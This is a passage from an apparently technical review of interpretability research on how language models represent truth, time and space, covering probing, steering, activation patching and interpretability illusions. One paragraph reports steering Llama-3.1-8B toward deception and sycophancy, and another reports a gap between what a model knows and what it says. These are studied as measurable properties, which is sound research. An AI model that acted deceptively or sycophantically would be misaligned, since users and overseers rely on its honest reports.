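- Activations at the end of the prompt contain the answer itself. When the researchers converted these directly into next-token scores, the top tokens were words such as "true" and "TRUE".

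Patching can't confirm that the model represents a statement's truth at the end of the statement, because copying a whole activation copies everything that differs between the two prompts, including which city the statement named and how strongly the model associates that city with Canada. The pattern also varied, since Llama-2-70B gathered information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

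### Making false translations look true

Steering is a more specific test, because it changes an activation along only one direction. Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third to label. One typical false statement was "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They took the directions from probes fitted on other material, such as statements about cities. They added the direction to the end-of-statement activations that patching had picked out if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.

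They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect:

(PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

PD is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. PD⁻ is its average for false statements, PD⁺ its average for true statements, and PD\* its average for false statements after the push. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PD⁻ is −0.6, PD⁺ is +0.8 and PD\* is +0.5. The push has then raised PD by 1.1, and the gap between PD⁻ and PD⁺ is 1.4, so the effect is 1.1/1.4 ≈ 0.79.

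A score of 0 means that the push had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The score for turning true statements false swaps the roles of the two classes. Both scores are averages, so 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the labels changed. Because the gap is in the denominator, a small change can produce a high score if the model barely distinguished true statements from false ones before the push.

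| Probe fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
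| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

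In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from sentences about cities, none of which involved Spanish, made the model treat wrong Spanish translations almost like right ones. The difference of means was also far better than logistic regression at changing the model's judgements, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression improved enough to close most of the gap between the methods. Every truth direction also scored at least 0.89 at making the model judge true statements false. Those scores are weaker evidence than the scores for making it judge false statements true, because a push that only garbled a statement might also lead the model to judge it false.

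Part of the gap at 13B may come from the scaling. Each push is scaled to produce the same change in its own probe's score. For the difference of means, the push is the full step between the two averages. For logistic regression, its length is that of the full step times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so at 60 degrees it is half as long. A fairer comparison would match the pushes by size or by side effects, as a later study did.

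Adding "smaller than" statements to the probes' training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but for no obvious reason it made their directions much worse for steering the 13B model.

### Directions from likely text

The last two rows of the table are a problem for the claim that these directions represent truth. The likely and unlikely text had no truth labels, and probes fitted on it distinguished true statements from false ones poorly. Yet in the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction fitted on this text scored 0.70 and 0.54, higher than the direction fitted on both kinds of number comparison.

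Marks and Tegmark could not answer this question, but they suggest a reason. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in these Spanish statements, so pushing the model towards "this is the sort of text one would expect" could be enough to make it answer TRUE.

All the statements in the steering test were also affirmative, so a push along the polarity-dependent direction t_P would raise the score, just as a push along the general direction t_G would (see the section on negation). The best 13B direction came from balanced data, in which t_P largely cancels, so t_P can't account for the whole effect. Steering negated Spanish statements would be a much better test, because the likely ones are usually false.

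### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had already used steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models answer questions more truthfully. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA to fit a linear probe to the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best one classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy.

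The method then steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes each token, it adds

α × σ × θ

to a chosen head's output. Here θ is that head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is a strength that the user sets. Li and colleagues compared three choices of θ, and Bajwa and Poesio report that the difference of means clearly beat both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

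The main score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Stronger steering made the answers more truthful but less helpful. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller.

Li and colleagues also report that the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it tells. The comparison favors the probe, because judging a finished answer is easier than writing a true one, and a probe that guessed would be right half the time.

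Later tests have been less favourable:

- *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) had GPT-5.1 judge the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found modest gains in truthfulness and informativeness.
- *TruthFlow* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3 on three other sets of questions. It transferred weakly and made the model's answers considerably worse.
- *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) tested three Llama models on TruthfulQA, and its own method beat inference-time intervention on four main measures.

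All three papers propose competing methods, so their authors had little reason to tune this one carefully. The scores are also hard to compare over time because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models that served as judges, so *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) could not reproduce the original figures exactly. Even so, the doubling on Alpaca looks specific to one model and one benchmark, rather than a sign that the method makes models truthful in general.

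### Judgements and behaviour

Changing how a model labels a text is also different from changing what it writes. Bajwa and Poesio measured both in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They measured judgement by the normalised indirect effect on the model's YES or NO answers to questions such as whether an assistant in a dialogue was being deceptive. To measure behaviour, they had the steered model write a reply, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10.

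On real conversations about high-stakes topics, pushing by twice the gap between the classes gave an indirect effect of 1.34, so the model judged ordinary conversations to be more high-stakes than the real high-stakes ones. But the rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On deception in role-play, the indirect effect reached 0.35, while the ratings changed by at most 1.3 points.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. With a push of one class gap towards sycophancy, the indirect effect on maths questions was −0.92, meaning that the model judged replies to be less sycophantic, but the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. The coherence rating of those replies was 4.17, compared with 9.21 at half the strength, so the high sycophancy rating may not mean much. Bajwa and Poesio used 24 replies per setting and didn't check the ratings against human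 ones.

These results concern properties other than factual truth, but they suggest caution about the Spanish experiment. That experiment is evidence that a direction affects how a model classifies statements, but this does not necessarily mean that it affects what the model writes.

### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether their domain-general direction steers better or worse than their domain-specific ones, which they had extracted by removing the shared directions first. The test used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

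log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

with and without a push at layer 15. The domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

Both effects are tiny. Suppose the model splits its probability between the two answers, with 75% on the correct one. Raising the gap by 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05, which brings the probability to 75.9%. Lowering the gap by 0.07 brings it to 73.7%. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model was already confident and right, and close to zero where it had given the wrong answer a higher probability. So the specific directions mostly strengthened answers that were already correct. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are modest and do not reliably change answers.

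The researchers multiplied the directions by −2. This seems most likely to push the model towards truth, although the minus sign suggests the opposite. In describing their sycophancy data, they call lying the positive class and honesty the negative one. If all their probes follow this convention, the directions point towards falsehood, and subtracting them pushes the model towards truth. The paper gives results only for −2. A run with +2 would have shown whether the effects reverse.

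There are several possible reasons why the general direction did worse:

- It may be the wrong mixture for this test. The researchers fitted it partly on sycophancy, whereas the questions asked for plain facts. In support of this explanation, the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the gap even more than the general one.
- It may be a sum of narrower directions, only some of which the model uses.
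- It may represent the truth of a finished claim, which doesn't help a model recall an answer. The general direction made both answers more likely, and the wrong one more so. A signal that roughly means "this text is true" could well do that.
- The difference may not reflect truth at all. Without random directions for comparison, it is hard to know how far an arbitrary push of the same size would move the gap.

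Ying and colleagues lean towards the first two explanations, and conclude that reliable control of behaviour seems to require domain-specific directions. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a direction from city statements had a large effect on judgements about Spanish words, so at least some directions can steer a model outside the domain they came from. The model's task in that experiment was to judge a statement rather than recall a fact, which favours the third explanation, but the two experiments also differ in their models, methods and push sizes.

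### The best probe and the best push

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses of a direction more systematically. Instead of testing two fixed methods, they built a continuous family of directions between them:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much the formula corrects for that covariance. When λ is very large, the correction disappears and w points along the difference of means. When λ is small, w is close to the direction that best separates the classes.

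In the six-statement example from the section on reading truth, the difference of means pointed along (0, 1) and logistic regression along (−1, 1). Setting λ to the average variance per entry, which is 8/3 in that example, gives a direction between them, (−1, 2).

The researchers adjusted the strength of each push so that every direction had the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities after 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. This removes the advantage that a longer push would have. The steering effect was the change in the log probability of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question minus that of the most likely false one.

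The best probes had λ close to the average variance, and the best steering directions had λ at least ten times as large. The table gives the results for truthfulness. Its last two columns compare the steering effect of a near-optimal probe direction with that of the difference of means. In the final column, the probing and steering texts had the same format.

| Model | AUROC of best probe | Effect of difference of means | Relative effect of probe direction | Same, with matched texts |
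|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.33 | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.60 | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.56 | 64% | 130% |

An effect of 0.33 multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.4, and an effect of 0.60 multiplies them by about 1.8. These effects are much larger than Ying and colleagues', although Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions on some questions from a benchmark and tested them on others from the same benchmark.

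The exception is Gemma with matched texts, where the effect of the difference of means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 and the probe direction steered better. Even there, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property (truthfulness or sentiment). The finding that steering and probing work best along different directions is therefore robust, but the difference of means is not always better for steering.

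The most interesting evidence is in the comparison of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for truthfulness stayed accurate while the steering effect nearly vanished:

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC, truthfulness | Steering effect, truthfulness | Steering effect, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 1.065 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.974 |
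| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 1.135 |

The effect for sentiment stayed high at late layers, so a push there can change the output. The model has probably finished using this truth information by about layer 20, but the information stays in the residual stream, where a probe can still read it. The layer with the best probe can therefore be a poor place to steer. Bajwa and Poesio found something similar for sycophancy, which they read best at layer 19 but steered best at layers 6 to 10.

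Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their accuracy above chance, while steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The maps were less accurate on the test material than on neutral text, which may explain some of the loss.

It is less clear which method works best for steering behaviour other than judgements of truth. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B followed. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while an average of four logistic regression probes scored 0.530. The first direction was apparently the difference of means with the covariance correction, so its failure fits Sadeghi and Becker's pattern. The averaged probes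 show that logistic regression can still produce a good steering direction.

### Controls for steering

Any large enough push will change a model's output, so an expected change is not enough to show that the model uses a property. The most basic control is to push by the same amount along random directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a learned direction for correct answers produced a difference of 9.1 percentage points between the strongest forward and backward pushes. A random direction produced a difference of −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one produced −0.3. The learned direction had a larger effect than these controls by at least 4 points in each of six models.

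Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a much larger contrast for output language, which is easier to measure. At layer 18 of a small Qwen model, shifting the activations from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for an equally long shift in a random direction.

Random directions are a weak control because they are almost at right angles to everything the model represents. A direction for a related property is a harder test. Marks and Tegmark did not report results for random directions, but their directions from likely text provided this harder test, and the results were less favourable than they would probably have been with random directions.

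A push may also raise the probability of every answer, as Ying and colleagues' general direction did. To control for this, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes measuring how much a push changes the log probability of the correct answer and of random tokens, and counting only the difference between the two changes as an effect on truth.

The test material should also differ from the material used to find the direction. *The Confidence Manifold* used 200 questions to find its direction and 617 others to test it, but the two sets could still share quirks of wording. Srivastav took the directions and the test prompts from separate collections of text. Finding a direction with statements about cities and testing it on statements about Spanish words is stricter still, because the subject changes too.

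Finally, the push should leave the model's other abilities intact. Srivastav checked whether steered replies kept their meaning and whether the model could still answer 200 school science questions. Moderate pushes often passed these checks, but strong ones in late layers led to repetition and badly formatted answers. Such checks matter for truth because a damaged model may give fewer false answers simply by answering fewer questions. Sadeghi and Becker saw a mild form of this when they pushed models towards "I don't know". In Llama, the push raised abstention by 44 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but also by 7 points on questions it had answered correctly. A random push with an equal side effect raised abstention on the first group by 7 points.

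A direction that passes all these checks on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors for a range of behaviours and found that they moved 29% to 43% of samples the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the effects depend heavily on the dataset and often weaken when the prompt changes.

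Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometric explanation. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Steering the model towards one concept then also shifts others, which can help or hinder depending on the input. If they are right, some of the failures would remain no matter how well researchers estimated the direction.

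## Changing a model's treatment of time and space along a direction

Pushing a model along a time direction is a more demanding test than pushing it along a truth direction. A push along a truth direction can only make a statement seem more or less true, whereas a push towards 1975 should produce answers near 1975. The results for years partly meet this standard, while those for cities and layouts are harder to interpret.

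### Time neurons and space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that track time or place. The part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately contains thousands of neurons. Roughly, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. Its input weights and output weights therefore each define a direction, and they searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes.

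One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers fixed its activation at a range of values on every token of prompts such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", where the next token is the digit for the decade. They tested one famous song, one film and one book, and changing the activation changed the predicted decade for all three.

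Three examples show that the neuron can affect a date, but not how often or how accurately it does so. The researchers also fixed the neuron's value on the "19" itself, so it may have favoured particular digits there without changing what the model represents about the song.

They then silenced two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where silencing each neuron raised the model's loss the most. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next token. A rise of 2.11 cuts that probability to about an eighth of its previous value, and a rise of 1.08 cuts it to about a third.

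| Neuron | Where silencing it did most damage | Worst case | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | Descriptions of climates | "Aw", the code for a tropical savanna climate | 2.11 |
| Space, L20.7423 | Statements about Europe | "Europe", after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" | 1.97 |
| Time, L18.9387 | Singles from around 1990 | The title of an album with a single released in 1993 | 2.25 |
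| Time, L19.3610 | Titles of songs and albums | The "!" in the album title "Louder!" | 1.08 |

These lists are consistent with the model using time and place, since a release date narrows down which album a single came from. But they include only the most extreme cases, and other explanations are possible. The text had often named the climate before the code, so L20.7573 may respond to tropical climates rather than locations. L20.7423 helped to predict "Europe" or a part of it in seven of its ten cases, so it seems to respond more to which continent a place is in than to its coordinates. Only two of the 20 cases for the time neurons involved completing a year.

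### Steering release dates

Modell ran a much larger test, using the curve that the Manifold Probe fits to release dates. At one layer, he changed the activation x for the last token of a title as follows:

x ← x + αφ(z)

Here z is the target year, φ(z) is the position of that year on the curve, relative to the curve's average, and α is 100. He used a three-dimensional curve for each layer, and tested 1,400 works, 200 from each decade from the 1950s through the 2010s. Each work had 2,240 interventions, one for each combination of the 32 layers and 70 target years.

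Success was the probability that the model completed a prompt about the release date with a year at most two years from the target. For a target of 1975, this is the total probability of 1973 to 1977.

The success rate peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It fell sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onwards it was no higher than without steering. It also depended heavily on the target year. Modell plots these results but gives no overall rate, and describes the interventions as having "some success". The model was about as likely to answer with a year as it was without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

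Probes can still read the release date in the late layers, where steering no longer works. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern for truthfulness. By the late layers, attention has probably moved the date from the title to the end of the prompt. The neuron in layer 19 could still change the decade because Gurnee and Tegmark fixed its activation at every token, including the last.

Multiplying φ(z) by 100 makes the result harder to interpret. As the paper defines it, φ(z) is roughly the average shift in activations for works from year z, so adding 100 times that shift moves the activation far beyond where real works lie. The formula may work without subtracting the original year's shift because that shift is so small by comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the model can use these directions to produce a date, but weaker evidence that the bends in the curve matter, because Modell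 did not compare the curve with a straight line.

### Birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, kept their pushes within the range found in real activations. They asked Llama-2-13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people, then predicted the model's answers, rather than the true years, from its activations. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions along which activations vary together with a target. Seven directions were enough to predict the answers with an R² of 0.91. They did the same for year of death, population, elevation, longitude and latitude, and R² was at least 0.79 for all except elevation (0.43).

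They then pushed activations along one direction at a time and asked the question again. For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, two of the directions gave these answers, where 1 and −1 are the strongest pushes:

| Strength of push | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 1815 | 1619 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 |
| Direction 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 |

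Heinzerling and Inui scored each direction by the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the model's answer, which was 0.91 for direction 1 and 0.98 for direction 5. Rank correlation measures only whether the answers come in the right order, not whether they change in even steps. For the population of Zittau, a German town, it was 0.98 even though the steps were very uneven. The model answered 40,000 without a push, 1.3 billion with a push of 0.2, and 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world, with pushes of 0.5 or more.

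Pushing the model along the direction therefore seems to raise or lower the number it gives, but the strength of the push doesn't reliably predict the size of the change. This may be because the model moves between numbers it has often seen, so a push has no effect until it is strong enough to reach the next familiar one.

### Moving cities

Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's activations for city names. They used a probe to change each activation in 80 small steps, moving the probe's estimate of the city's location either towards the true location or away from it. They then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city was in.

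Moving the estimates towards the truth raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its representation of space, and suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best.

The large drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edits may have damaged the activations. Steps that only increase a probe's error don't aim for any particular place, so they can produce an activation that represents no place at all, which would also lead to wrong answers. In a related test, random noise left accuracy unchanged, but this is evidence against the damage explanation only if the noise was as large as the edits.

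A better test is to shift the model's representation of a city's location towards a particular place. Chen and colleagues edited the activation for Tokyo until the probe's estimate moved towards Buenos Aires. They measured the effect with a separate classifier, trained to name the country from the last layer, rather than with the model's own output. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its prediction.

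### The year and the tense of a verb

A model can also use a year to choose a verb's tense, without being asked for a year. It should predict "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2050 there". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction responsible for this effect in OLMo2-7B.

They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by intervening. The steps are:

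1. Take a base prompt, such as "In 1960 there", and a source prompt, such as "In 2050 there".
2. At one layer, replace the projection of the base year's last token on the direction with the projection from the source prompt.
3. Check whether the model now predicts the tense that fits the source year, which here is "is", "are" or "will".
4. Adjust the direction to make this happen more often, then test it on new pairs.

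The score is the share of new pairs with the right tense after the swap. In 14% of the pairs, both years required the same tense, so a swap that did nothing would score 14%. A random direction also scored 14%. Trained directions worked from layer 4 to layer 22. The method scored 0% in a copy of the model with random weights, so it can't create the effect without a trained network.

The score has only two outcomes, past or not past, so it can't show whether the direction represents the year or only whether the year has already happened.

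The direction also worked with numbers that were not years. Van Adrichem and colleagues took projections from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" and put them into prompts about years. The swaps succeeded more than 90% of the time in five early layers, but only 62% of the time at layer 18 and 15% at layer 24. They suggest that the direction becomes specific to dates in later layers. In early layers, it may reflect little more than the number itself. All nine numbers taken from the sums would be in the past if read as years, so the test shows only that such numbers can make a prompt past tense, not future. Projections from phrases such as "In summary there" mostly failed, scoring at most 46%.

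### More than one kind of time

The verb tenses a model predicts also show which year it treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues define the year implied by tense as the first year for which the model assigns a higher probability to the present or future tense than to the past, and compare it with the year the model states when asked for the current one. In 13 models not trained as assistants, the year implied by tense was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

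They tried to move both years in versions of the smaller OLMo2-1B. With a target of 1988, the results were:

| Method | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt giving the year as 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| Training on text with all years shifted back by 35 | 1988 | 2020 |
| Editing the model's weights to change the stated year | 1988 | 2023 |
| Editing the model's weights to change the tense | 2023 | 1988 |

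The researchers trained one version of the model with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation. In that version, across 351 target years, the prompt set the stated year exactly right 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by tense only 1.7% of the time. The gap was smaller in some other models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 100% and 53%. In Gemma3-4B, the order reversed, with 23% for the stated year and 40% for the tense.

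These results are evidence against a single "time" variable used in every task, because changing such a variable would change both the stated year and the tense. When the researchers disabled parts of OLMo2-7B, the tense consistently depended on the tokens of the year, but they found no consistent location for the stated current year.

The tense task may not involve a representation of "now". A model could simply have learned that "was" tends to follow "In 1960 there". If so, it would have no representation of the current year for a system prompt to update. In support of this, the tense predictions of both OLMo2 models closely followed how often each tense came after each year in their training text.

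None of these experiments tests whether different kinds of date share the same direction. A simple check would be to shift the model's activations at the year in "In 1960 there" along a direction fitted on release dates and see whether the tense of the model's continuation changes.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet study another kind of time, the number of sentences since a document last changed language. When they shifted an activation from the average for one count towards the average for another, a decoder output the intended count 94.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a random shift of the same size. But when they shifted the count from one to two and measured whether the model predicted English or German next, the effect was no larger than that of an equal shift along the count of sentences since the topic last changed. The difference between the two effects averaged −0.005 and was positive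 in five of ten models.

The models' predictions depended on the schedule of language switches, so the models used some information about it. Either they used different directions, or the intervention was at the wrong layer or token. Changing a decoder's output by moving activations along a direction is therefore not enough to show that the model uses that direction.

### Pushing objects left or behind

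Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the relation vectors described earlier affect a model's answers. They asked Llama-3.2-3B where an object was and added the vector for one relation to the activation of the last token before the answer. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the word for that relation.

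| Relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it has several tokens. This can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse. Projecting the nearly perpendicular vectors for "in front" and "behind" onto the fitted axes may also have weakened them, but that would have affected both.

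More importantly, the score doesn't show whether the vector changes the object's position in the model's representation of the scene or only promotes a word. The researchers applied the vector just before the answer, which was the name of the relation. A vector that simply made "above" more likely as the next word would also score 100 out of 100, even if the model had no representation of the scene.

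To tell these apart, an experiment could apply the push earlier, at the name of the object, and then ask questions for which the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose that the text places a cup to the left of a plate, and the push moves the cup to the right:

| Question | If the push moves the cup | If the push promotes "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cup relative to the plate? | Right | Right |
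| Where is the plate relative to the cup? | Left | Right |
| Which is further left, the cup or the plate? | The plate | Still the cup |

Only the first question resembles the one in the experiment. The swaps by Song and colleagues are more like the proposed test because they changed the positions attached to objects.

### Directions that create their own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes a further problem. Swapping the projection on a well-chosen direction can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

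Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is −1 for past years and 1 for future years, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the tense, with positive values favouring "will", but it is 0 for every year in the data. The model must then be getting the tense from somewhere else. Swapping in values from a future year has these effects on a past one:

| What the swap replaces | Resulting activation | Effect on tense |
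|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the projection on (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Only the projection on (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing the whole activation has no effect, because this activation plays no part in determining the tense. But swapping only the component along (1, 1) makes the model predict "will". This direction combines an entry that varies with the year but doesn't affect the prediction with one that can affect the prediction but never varies. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect would pick a direction like this.

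Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in a direction among the neurons of one layer. The part of that direction that best distinguished two kinds of sentence had no effect on the layer's output, because the neurons' output weights cancelled it. The illusion also occurred with subspaces of 100 dimensions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute that this case involves a dormant pathway. People can disagree about what counts as dormant, because an entry that stays constant in one set of sentences may vary in other text, where the model might use it.

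Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general account that doesn't depend on settling that question. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the example, the effects are +1 and −1, which add up to 0. So swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation only if swapping the other directions moves the output the opposite way.

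On CausalGym, a published set of intervention tests, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the network's normal effect instead of rewarding larger effects. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place.

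The tense direction is the result in this section most vulnerable to the illusion, because van Adrichem and colleagues trained it to change the output. Their controls with random directions and random weights don't rule out the illusion, because it arises when a method searches a trained network. Their score also counts only whether the tense is right, so it can't be used to detect an excessive effect. They found separately that disabling early layers at the year's tokens changes the tense. This supports the direction better than the controls do, though less so at later layers.

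The directions for release dates, birth years and spatial relations are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers fitted them without running any interventions. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 0), which leaves out the unused pathway. A large enough change along a direction can still produce states that never normally occur in the model. This is a greater concern for Modell's multiple of 100 than for Heinzerling and Inui's edits, which stayed within the observed range.

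## Theory and toy models of how linear directions arise

Several theories try to explain why language models trained only to predict the next token develop linear directions for properties such as truth, time and place. These theories depend on an exact definition of a linear representation. The most influential definition starts from the model's last step, which turns an activation into next-token scores.

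### A concept as a contrast between words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this last step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word y, and ∝ means "proportional to". The paper defines a concept through pairs of output words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the step from the first word's vector to the second's points in the same direction, γ_W, for every pair.

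The direction γ_W reads the concept from an activation. According to the formula,

log P(queen | x) − log P(king | x) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

so the log odds of "queen" over "king" rise steadily with the activation's projection on γ_W. Unlike a fitted probe, γ_W shouldn't pick up something that merely correlates with gender, because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender.

Steering requires a second direction, λ_W, which is the step from a text such as "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England,". Adding λ_W should change the gender of the next word but not its language or any other concept that can vary freely alongside gender. So λ_W·γ_W must be positive, and λ_W·γ_Z must be 0 for every such concept Z.

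Suppose that the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for the change from English to French:

| Vector added to the activation | Change in log odds of female | Change in log odds of French |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which reads gender | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), which steers gender | +1 | 0 |

### Angles that the outputs do not fix

In this example, the reading directions for gender and language are 45 degrees apart, but that angle depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so it isn't evidence that the two concepts are related. Suppose we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b) and every activation (c, d) with (c, c + d). The product of any activation and any word vector stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. The reading directions are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. A change to the activations can compensate for any invertible matrix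 applied to the word vectors, so the training objective doesn't determine the angles.

Park and colleagues therefore propose a different way to measure angles, the causal inner product, in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles. They estimate it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. This relies on the assumption that, for a randomly chosen word, the value of one concept carries no information about the other. The same matrix also converts a reading direction into a steering direction:

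λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) both turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) and makes the new product of the two reading directions 0. The theory allows a family of such matrices, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing one.

In tests of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, mostly grammatical contrasts and translations, each concept's word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did, except for the step from a thing to one of its parts. A French–Spanish direction computed from single words also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages. Steering the model along the gender direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

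Most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles too. The post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* also disputes the paper's conclusions about orthogonality. Checking whether steering one concept changes the others is a better test. In the plotted examples, steering gender raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king".

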